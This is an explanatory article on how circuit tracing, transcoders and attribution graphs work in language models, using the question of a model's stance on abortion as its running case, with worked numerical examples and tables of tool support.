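# Tracing how a language model arrives at an answer on a contested topic: attribution graphs, feature clusters and the case of abortion

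## What does it mean to trace an answer inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, by scoring every piece in its vocabulary as a possible continuation of the text so far. Researchers can read every number inside an open model while it runs, but producing the first word of a reply takes billions of multiplications, and the numbers alone don't show which of them mattered. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this computation as steps a person can follow. One of its methods, circuit tracing, identifies the internal units that were active on a single prompt, estimates how strongly each one affected the others and the next word, and draws the result as an attribution graph.

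*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names a state capital or plans a rhyme. Whether abortion should be legal is a different sort of question, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an attribution graph of a model's stance on it.

### The answer, the stated reasons and the computation

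In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185 Politics January Survey* (2026) asked 8,512 American adults whether abortion should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. Of these, 23 percent chose legal in all cases, 37 percent legal in most, 28 percent illegal in most and 11 percent illegal in all. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a question with the same options to a small Meta model whose weights anyone can download and inspect.

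Suppose a model replies that abortion should be legal in most cases, because a woman has the right to decide about her own body. Researchers can study the text of the model's answers, recording which position it takes, if any, and how often. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, did this with six deployed assistants, asking each "So should abortion be legal?" and pressing twice for a direct reply. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it laid out both sides without endorsing one. When the user had revealed nothing about their own views, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 2 percent of its answers, and the other five assistants declined in 98 to 100 percent of theirs. Studies like this need no access to the inside of a model. They can show that an answer changes with the user or the wording, but not what inside the model makes it change.

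The reasons in the reply are a separate object of study, though the same process produced both the word "legal" and the clause about a woman's right to decide. If the clause comes after the verdict, the written clause cannot have contributed to the word "legal", because the model had not yet written it, but some internal counterpart of it may have. If the reasons come first, they are part of the model's input when it writes the verdict and may shape what follows.

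Different computations inside the model could produce the same sentence. It could come from a stock phrase that was common in the training text, from internal units that represent bodily autonomy and fetal life and push in opposite directions, or from a habit of giving moderate replies to political questions that the model learned late in training. Dasdan and colleagues point out that an output does not by itself reveal which internal features produced it, or how it would change under wording that nobody tested. Tracing the answer means finding out which of these routes, or what mixture of them, the model took, by following contributions from the words of the prompt, through intermediate steps, to the score of the word that came out. A list of active units is not enough, since a unit can be active without affecting that word.

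### From the prompt to the first word

Before the model can process the question, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens. Llama's vocabulary has separate entries for " abortion" with its leading space, for " abortions" and for "Abort".

For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1-8B. This list is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The stream then passes through 32 layers, and each layer has two parts:

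- **Attention** moves information between positions. At the start, the vector at "legal" holds little more than the word itself. Attention lets each position read from earlier ones, so that the last position, where the reply begins, can take in that the question concerns abortion and offers four options.
- **The MLP** (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, 14,336 per layer in this model. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the current contents of the stream, and adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream in proportion to that number.

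Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector x at a position:

x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

The attention layers and neurons only add to the vector, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the initial lookup and everything they added. This makes tracing conceivable, because a sum can be split into its terms.

At the end the model compares the final vector at the last position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result of each comparison is a logit, the raw score of that token as the next one. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities:

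P(token) = e^(logit of the token) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

For example, if " legal" had a logit 2 points above " illegal", it would be e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The software around the model then draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again for the next one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Dasdan and colleagues ran Llama at a temperature of 0.5, which means dividing every logit by 0.5 before the draw. This would double the 2-point gap and raise the odds to about 55 to 1. So explaining why the model wrote "legal" and not "illegal" means explaining the gap between two logits at one position.

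### Neurons, superposition and features

Many of a language model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them difficult units to trace even though they are the obvious choice. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this "polysemanticity", and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in image models that fire on both poetry and dice. Something similar can happen with moral prompts. Dasdan and colleagues note that a neuron that encodes both competitive sports and strategic competition may fire on the Prisoner's Dilemma regardless of the dilemma's moral content. Anyone reading a list of neurons active on the abortion prompt should expect similar coincidences.

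The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a pattern across many neurons) instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, measuring the network's state along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A function that sets negative numbers to zero then recovers the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two concepts are present together, their arrows partly cancel, and the measurement along each is only 0.5. This interference matters less when concepts rarely occur together. Abortion is a good candidate for superposition, since most text has nothing to do with it.

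If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network trained on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Their autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

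x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ ≥ 0 is how active that feature is. The set of directions is called the "dictionary". Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the total feature activity, so the network has to rebuild x from only a few features at a time.

The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to other San Francisco landmarks. The dictionaries left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65 percent of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Features are part of the dictionary that researchers trained, not part of the model, and a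 different dictionary would give somewhat different features. Circuit tracers mostly use a related network, the transcoder, which learns to imitate an MLP layer.

Researchers now disagree about whether tracing needs a dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they built a circuit-tracing method directly on neurons. This removes one source of error, because the method doesn't have to approximate the neurons with something else. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a circuit made of few neurons is easy to read only if each neuron's role in it is clear.

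### Features that respond to abortion

Neuronpedia is a public website that gives each feature a page, or dashboard, with an automatically written label and a list of the tokens the feature promotes most. One page covers a feature in layer 30 of the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. A language model labelled the feature as responding to terms from the abortion debate and its political and ethical implications. The feature was active on 0.097 percent of the tokens in the site's sample. The tokens it promotes most include " abortion" (0.42), " pro" (0.39), " Roe" (0.34) and " unborn" (0.30), where each number measures how strongly the feature directly raises that token's logit.

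The token " pro" could begin either "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Opponents of abortion favour the word "unborn", while both sides use "Roe", from the Supreme Court case *Roe v. Wade*. The feature looks like a marker of the debate, and it could plausibly be active whichever way an answer went. A feature in layer 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B-IT is even more clearly about abortion. According to Neuronpedia, it promotes " abortion" (1.66), the Spanish and Portuguese " aborto" (1.26) and " miscarriage" (0.96). Neither feature's page lists "legal" or "illegal" among the ten most promoted tokens, although an explanation of the stance would have to account for the gap between those two.

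This is largely because of how labels are produced. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a label, a short description of what they have in common. Using only that description, it then sorts new texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. A label that passes this test is a good predictor of what activates the feature, but the test doesn't measure how the feature affects the output.

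Labels that seem to name a side therefore need particular care. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Neuronpedia shows two automatic labels by different language models. One mentions abortion and pro-life stances, and the other mentions pro-life and pro-choice ideologies. The tokens the feature promotes, such as " advocates", " rights" and " activists", would suit either camp. Neuronpedia labels a feature in layer 17 of Llama 3.1-8B "pro-life themes", but the tokens it promotes most are "ingly" (0.07) and "pg" (0.06), with values close to zero. The feature may still matter through its effects on later layers, because the token list covers only its direct effect on the output. But the dashboard doesn't show whether it moves an answer towards a ban. Learned features can also look as mixed as neurons do. Neuronpedia labels one in Google's Gemma 3 27B "abortion laws, biology,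 Thai scripts".

Templeton and colleagues say that separate evidence is needed to show that a concept is reliably present when a feature is active and that changing the feature's activation changes behaviour in a relevant way. They also warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. Similarly, a feature for pro-life arguments could be active because the model is about to endorse one, rebut one, or list one next to an opposing argument.

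### Why a contested question is harder to trace than a factual one

The standard example of a successful trace is a question of fact. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Their graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also showed a more direct shortcut. To test the graph, they suppressed the Dallas features in the model, which weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento".

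In the Texas example, the agreed answer gave researchers a token to explain and suggested an intermediate step to look for. It also let them predict the result of the swap precisely. If the Texas step is real, replacing it with California must lead to Sacramento and to no other city. Timoneda's preregistered plan, however, treats abortion as a question with no widely accepted answer, and Pew's respondents split 60 to 38 between legal and illegal. Nobody knows in advance what the step corresponding to "Texas" should be, or even whether there is one. If a researcher suppresses a feature labelled "bodily autonomy" and the answer moves from "legal in most cases" to a list of arguments on both sides, it's hard to tell whether the experiment removed a reason or merely disturbed the model.

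In training, a model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to produce answers that human raters rank highly. Timoneda notes that the rules for ranking answers are full of judgment calls about when a model should answer, stay neutral or refuse. When Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza as a control, all six assistants adapted their answers to the user's taste. It is therefore fairly clear that much of their restraint on abortion comes from judgment calls in training, and not from an inability to take sides. A trace of a hedged reply on abortion may mostly show how the model hedges, while any leaning towards one side may be hidden by the hedging or absent. In a commercial assistant, some of the restraint may also come from outside the network, for instance from a filter that alters an answer before the user sees it, and tracing the model would not reveal that.

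Long answers are also harder to trace. "Austin" is a single token, while a reply on abortion can run to hundreds (Dasdan and colleagues capped theirs at 600), and the model computes each token in a separate pass that takes in all the text it has already written. A reply may begin with a remark that the issue is complex, and the stance may come two hundred tokens later, if at all. Any stance that late is computed from an input that includes the model's own earlier sentences.

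A one-word verdict on abortion is much easier to trace than an essay, and a researcher can elicit one by changing the question. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study in which people rated AI answers, asks "Should abortion be legal?", which invites a "yes" or a "no" as the first word. Demanding one of Pew's four options has a similar effect. Either way, the researcher has a clean pair of tokens to compare, but the change may distort what is being studied. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 language models on questions about their preferences and let them reply that both options were equal or that it depends. The share of such neutral replies ranged from 48 to 100 percent across models. For many models, a one-word verdict on abortion may therefore exist only because the prompt ruled out other replies.

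## How does a circuit tracer turn one answer into a graph?

The vector that leaves a model's last layer is a sum, so it's easy to split into terms. But each term depends on earlier ones through nonlinear steps, and many of the terms come from neurons that are hard to interpret. Circuit tracing addresses these problems by replacing the MLP layers with a network of more readable features and holding the model's other nonlinear parts fixed for a single prompt.

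The method described here comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which builds on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). In that earlier paper, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study how GPT-2 small completes a span of years so that the end year is later than the start year.

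Both groups preferred transcoders to sparse autoencoders for the same reason. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one place in the model, which helps show what the model represents there but not how an MLP layer computed it. A transcoder takes the same input as the MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Its features therefore replace the layer's nonlinear step, and researchers can calculate how one feature affects the next without analyzing the original neurons.

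### Training a readable stand-in

A cross-layer transcoder has a separate set of features for each layer of the model. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ. The activations of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

Each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) is one feature's encoder vector, the direction in the stream that activates it. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Most features are zero on any given token.

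The transcoder then predicts the output of the MLP at layer ℓ, using features from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Each column of these matrices is a feature's decoder vector, which the feature adds to the prediction in proportion to its activation. A feature in layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and for every layer above it. In a per-layer transcoder, the simpler design, only the last term exists, so each feature writes only to its own layer.

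Training minimises the sum of two quantities. If y(ℓ) is the MLP's true output, they are

reconstruction error = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity penalty = λ · sum over all features of tanh( c · ‖d‖ · a )

where a is a feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined together, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh climbs from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Including ‖d‖ closes a loophole, since training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate.

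Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of this kind on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token across all layers, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7 percent. Even with 30 million features, the stand-in missed a good part of what Haiku's MLP layers do.

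Features can write to later layers because models often represent the same thing repeatedly across layers. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder produced a seven-step path in which every step was another Copenhagen feature. The cross-layer version reduced all of these to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but the stand-in no longer has the same causal structure as the model. If the repetition itself affected the computation, the shorter graph will not show it.

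### Making the stand-in exact for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of its MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs on text that the original 18-layer model continued correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes trivial cases. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. Small errors in early layers change the input to later layers, where the errors grow.

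Studying a replacement model can't show why the original model wrote "legal" if the replacement might have written something else. The researchers therefore adjust the replacement model to the specific prompt in two ways.

The circuit tracer first runs the original model on the prompt and records the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and position. It then adds this difference back as a constant error term, which appears in the graph as an error node. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no causes of their own in the graph and no interpretation.

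They also freeze two nonlinear parts of the computation that the transcoder doesn't replace. One is the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. The other is normalisation, in which the model divides the stream by a measure of its size before passing it to a layer. If the researchers fix both at the values they had on this prompt, attention becomes a weighted sum with known weights and normalisation becomes division by a known number. Because the attention pattern is frozen, a graph can show that information travelled from " abortion" to the end of the prompt but not why attention carried it there, a limitation covered in a later section.

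The result is the local replacement model. It reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly, but it is built to do so, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, such as a tangent line, which meets a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. To see how far the replacement model diverges from the original, researchers have to make the same change in both and compare the effects.

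### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the logits of likely next tokens. The same feature can appear several times if it is active at several positions.

An edge from a source s to a target t measures the direct effect of one on the other:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. Because everything between the two is now linear, w is an ordinary product of vectors and matrices:

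w(s→t) = sum over layers k of d_s(k) · J(k→t) · e_t

The sum runs over each layer k from the source's layer to the one before the target's. The source writes the vector d_s(k) into layer k, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J(k→t) carries a vector from layer k at the source's position to the target's layer and position. It adds up all the routes between them, and each step of a route either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) with its frozen weight. If the target is a logit, the vector for that token replaces e_t.

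Computing the weight between each source and target separately would take far too long, so the program works backward from one target at a time. It starts from the target's encoder vector and runs once in reverse through the frozen model, which gives the weights of all the sources that feed that target. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, the program can start with the logits, then repeatedly pick the feature that seems most influential so far, and stop when it has enough nodes.

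The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU. For an active feature, this input equals the activation, so the graph accounts for all of the feature's activity, though some of it may come from error nodes.

Someone has to choose which logits the graph starts from. The circuit-tracer library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95 percent of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two logits. This seems the natural choice for a one-word verdict on abortion, because anything that raises " legal" and " illegal" equally cancels out, leaving what affects the choice between them.

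### A graph small enough to compute by hand

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the opposite of "hot" with " cold". The graph has two tokens ("opposite" and "hot"), three features, one error node and one logit. The first feature responds to temperature, the second responds to heat, and the third promotes the word "cold". Tokens and error nodes have no activation, so they count as 1. Every feature's input is above its threshold.

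| From | To | Activation of source | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | promotes "cold" | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "hot" | temperature | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "hot" | heat | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| temperature | promotes "cold" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| error node | promotes "cold" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| promotes "cold" | logit of " cold" | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| temperature | logit of " cold" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| heat | logit of " cold" | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
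| error node | logit of " cold" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature's activation is the sum of its incoming edges. The temperature feature's only input is 2 from "hot", so its activation is 2. The feature that promotes "cold" has an activation of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The logit is 5 + 2 − 2 + 1 = 6.

The table can also be used to predict the effect of removing a feature. Without the temperature feature, the logit would lose that feature's direct contribution of 2. The feature that promotes " cold" would also fall from 5 to 4, lowering the logit by another 1. In total, the logit would drop from 6 to 3. Removing the heat feature would raise the logit by 2, because that feature suppresses " cold".

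### Influence and pruning

Real graphs are much too large to read this way. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers need a way to discard most of the graph without losing the important paths.

They first replace each edge by its absolute value and divide it by the total of the edges entering the same node, so that the inputs of every node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. The entry of A for a pair of nodes is the source's direct share in the target. The entry of A² covers paths with two steps, A³ covers three, and so on. Adding them gives the influence matrix:

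B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and B holds the total strength of all paths from one node to another. A node's influence on the answer is its entry in the row of B that belongs to the logit. If there are several logits, the program averages their rows, weighted by the probabilities of the tokens.

In the example, the absolute values of the edges into the logit add up to 10. The feature that promotes "cold" accounts for 0.5 of that total, temperature and heat for 0.2 each, and the error node for 0.1. The feature that promotes "cold" gets 0.6 of its input from "opposite", 0.2 from temperature and 0.2 from the error node.

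| Node | Direct share | Through other nodes | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| promotes "cold" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "hot" | 0 | 0.3 through temperature, 0.2 through heat | 0.5 |
| temperature | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "opposite" | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| heat | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| error node | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.2 |

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until together they account for a chosen fraction of the total influence, 80 percent by default. The total here is 2.0, and the top four nodes account for 1.6, exactly 80 percent, so pruning removes the heat feature and the error node.

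A second step prunes edges. The program scores each edge by multiplying its share in its target by the target's influence, then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98 percent of the total score. In the example, five edges remain after the first step. The lowest-scoring one, from temperature to the feature that promotes "cold", has about 8 percent of the total, so this step removes nothing.

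Heat was the only node that worked against the answer. Pruning uses absolute values, so it removed heat because its influence was weak and would have kept a strong opposing feature. But a reader of the pruned graph would conclude that everything in the model favoured " cold". On a contested question the opposing features may be the interesting ones, so it would be sensible to check the signs of the edges before pruning, or to raise the threshold.

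Influence seems to pick out nodes that affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and recorded how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This is a good reason to distrust a list that ranks units only by activation, the weakest of the three predictors.

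### How much of the computation a graph captures

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of readable parts and how much of error. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both compactly:

- **Replacement score:** the fraction of influence on the logit that runs all the way from the tokens through features, without starting at an error node.
- **Completeness score:** the fraction of each node's input that comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the logit.

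In the example, the two tokens have a combined influence of 0.8 and the error node has 0.2. Every path starts at one of these three, so the replacement score is 0.8. The completeness score uses the share of each node's input that comes from readable nodes. This share is 90 percent for the logit, 80 percent for the feature that promotes "cold", and 100 percent for the other two features. Their average, weighted by 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is 0.9. Completeness is the more lenient measure because a node with mostly known inputs raises the score even when a path breaks off further back.

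Anything the program prunes counts as error, which lowers the example's replacement score from 0.8 to 0.6 and its completeness score from 0.9 to about 0.78.

For a real prompt about contacting patent examiners by telephone, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. Completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Even in the cross-layer graph, nearly two fifths of the influence on the answer traced back to error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, around 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness.

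The pruning threshold trades these scores against size. On an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained the following:

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Published diagrams are smaller still, because researchers pick out the nodes they find interesting and group them. Neuronpedia's graph tool computes its own versions of the two scores for such a selection. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these versions count only influence that flows through the features the user has grouped. A low score from this tool may mean that the transcoder failed, or only that the user left out features such as those that mark the prompt as a question.

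### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues used these steps to graph how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They labelled the features in the pruned graph by hand and grouped those with similar roles into supernodes (see the next section). In the resulting diagram, features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. This group, the path through Texas and the shortcut around it all fed the features that promote " Austin".

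The graph described the stand-in, so after settling the labels and groups, the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the group that promotes capitals and left Texas largely unchanged, whereas suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and left that group largely unchanged. Haiku's answers changed accordingly. It named the capitals of other states when Dallas was suppressed, and completed the sentence with something other than a capital when the group that promotes capitals was suppressed.

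For the swap that made Haiku write "Sacramento", the researchers needed features for California, which aren't active on a sentence about Dallas. They found these features by tracing the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swaps to places outside the United States also worked, though in some cases the new features had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for these places may fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

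Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and published the probabilities. For the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model gave " Austin" a probability of 0.441. They then multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and raised those of the California features to ten times their original value. " Sacramento" rose to 0.303 and became the most likely token, and " Austin" fell to 0.087.

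Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the output, and Ameisen and colleagues say they choose the strength by trial. They suspect that such large multipliers are necessary because the features capture only part of a mechanism, and the rest keeps working as before. So it's safer to treat the swap as evidence that a Texas step exists and matters than as a measure of how much it matters.

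Some of the agreement in such tests is also automatic. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so the researchers apply the change up to a chosen layer, hold the MLP outputs fixed until then, and let the rest of the model run. If the graph has an edge from A to B, suppressing A will almost necessarily lower B, because the test uses the same frozen weights as the graph. The graph can still be wrong about the next step, from B to C and on to the output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as "Sacramento", which the procedure did not force.

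### The tools, and the models they can trace

Anthropic announced the method's public release in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracer library as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, built a web interface for it. Circuit-tracer computes a graph from a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, then prunes and displays it. Users can also set any feature to a new value to see how the output changes.

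Neuronpedia users can do all of this without programming. They can type a prompt to get a pruned graph, click on a node to see its label and the texts that activate it, and group nodes together. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a new option to change features from within the graph. By then users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site, according to a review of circuit research by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from the same month.

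The choice of model depends mostly on which models have transcoders, since every MLP layer needs one. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a set with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and a set with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours. Draye and colleagues trained a smaller set for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s. Storing the activations for this run would have taken about 20 terabytes without compression.

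Per-layer transcoders are easier to train because researchers can train each layer separately. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared many designs on GPT-2 and found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave better replacement scores, even with the same number of parameters, though per-layer ones weren't dramatically worse. For most open models, only per-layer transcoders exist. Researchers can also skip the transcoder and trace the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues do.

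When Hanna and colleagues described the library in November 2025, it worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The limit has since moved. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a package page for a copy of the library, lists these ready-made sets:

| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
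| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20 billion | cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 0.27 to 27 billion | per-layer |

Gemma 3 is probably the most useful of these for questions about stance, because its transcoders cover both the base models and the versions that Google trained to follow instructions. They come from a Google DeepMind release that also includes cross-layer transcoders, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2*. For Gemma 2, the package's demonstration traces the instruction-tuned model with transcoders trained on the base model. That may be good enough for questions about state capitals, but it's riskier for abortion, because a habit of declining to take sides comes largely from the later training, and transcoders trained on the base model may have no feature for it.

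The list isn't exhaustive, so it may be possible to trace Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Dasdan and colleagues asked about abortion, even though it isn't listed. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that circuit-tracer could now handle any model in the Transformers library if the user has transcoders for it and writes a short mapping of its parts. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, added support for a set of transcoders that researchers at Meta had trained.

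The same update added graphs with a new kind of node to Neuronpedia, so far only for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The OpenMOSS team had trained a readable replacement for the attention layers too, and its nodes come with a list of the features that made attention move information from one position to another. These lists provide some of the information that is missing when attention is frozen.

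Long prompts are hard to trace with any of these models, because the number of active features grows with the length of the text and the matrix of edges grows even faster. The package analyzes at most 7,500 features by default. It can easily trace a one-word verdict on abortion, but a stance that appears two hundred tokens into a reply would need a much larger graph, or one that leaves out more features.

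Tracing also needs a model's weights and all its intermediate activations. Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model. Only OpenAI could draw the graph for GPT-5.5, which took a position on abortion in nearly all of Timoneda's tests.

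## How are the units in a graph chosen, grouped and named?

Even after pruning, the graph of one short sentence can be too large to read. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) started from 1,182 features for the Dallas sentence on Gemma-2 2B. A person or a program has to sort these features into a few named groups, and the finished diagram depends heavily on how they do it. It also depends on whether the graph was built from transcoder features or the model's own neurons in the first place.

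### Neurons or features

Researchers turned to features because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". That year Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

A dictionary can in principle give each concept its own unit, even when the network spreads that concept across many neurons. But using a dictionary introduces error nodes, which accounted for nearly two fifths of the influence in the patent-examiner graph described earlier. Using neurons as the units avoids this error and needs no extra training.

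But a graph of neurons might be hopelessly large. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1-8B with a grammar task. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the gap between the two logits measures how strongly it does. They ranked the neurons by attribution, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. They then calculated

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap in the full model − gap with nothing)

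where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does the whole job by itself. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, in which case the score should be close to 0. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and with about 200 both scores were nearly perfect. The model has 458,752 neurons.

Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had measured them at the output of the MLP, after the layer had mixed their contributions together. Measuring each neuron's activation before the mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suspect this is because the layer's nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network's concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons.

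The other reason was a noisy way of assigning credit. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP, which computes

attribution = activation × gradient of the output in a frozen copy of the model

As in the transcoder method, the frozen copy holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed. It must also handle the neurons' own nonlinearity, which the transcoder method avoids. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. RelP treats the nonlinear part of the gate as a constant and halves the gradient at the product, so that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

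A small circuit can still be hard to read. On the Dallas question, the same method found 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned model. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those Lindsey and colleagues found with features in Claude. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but changing those of the "state" group left the top answer unchanged. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

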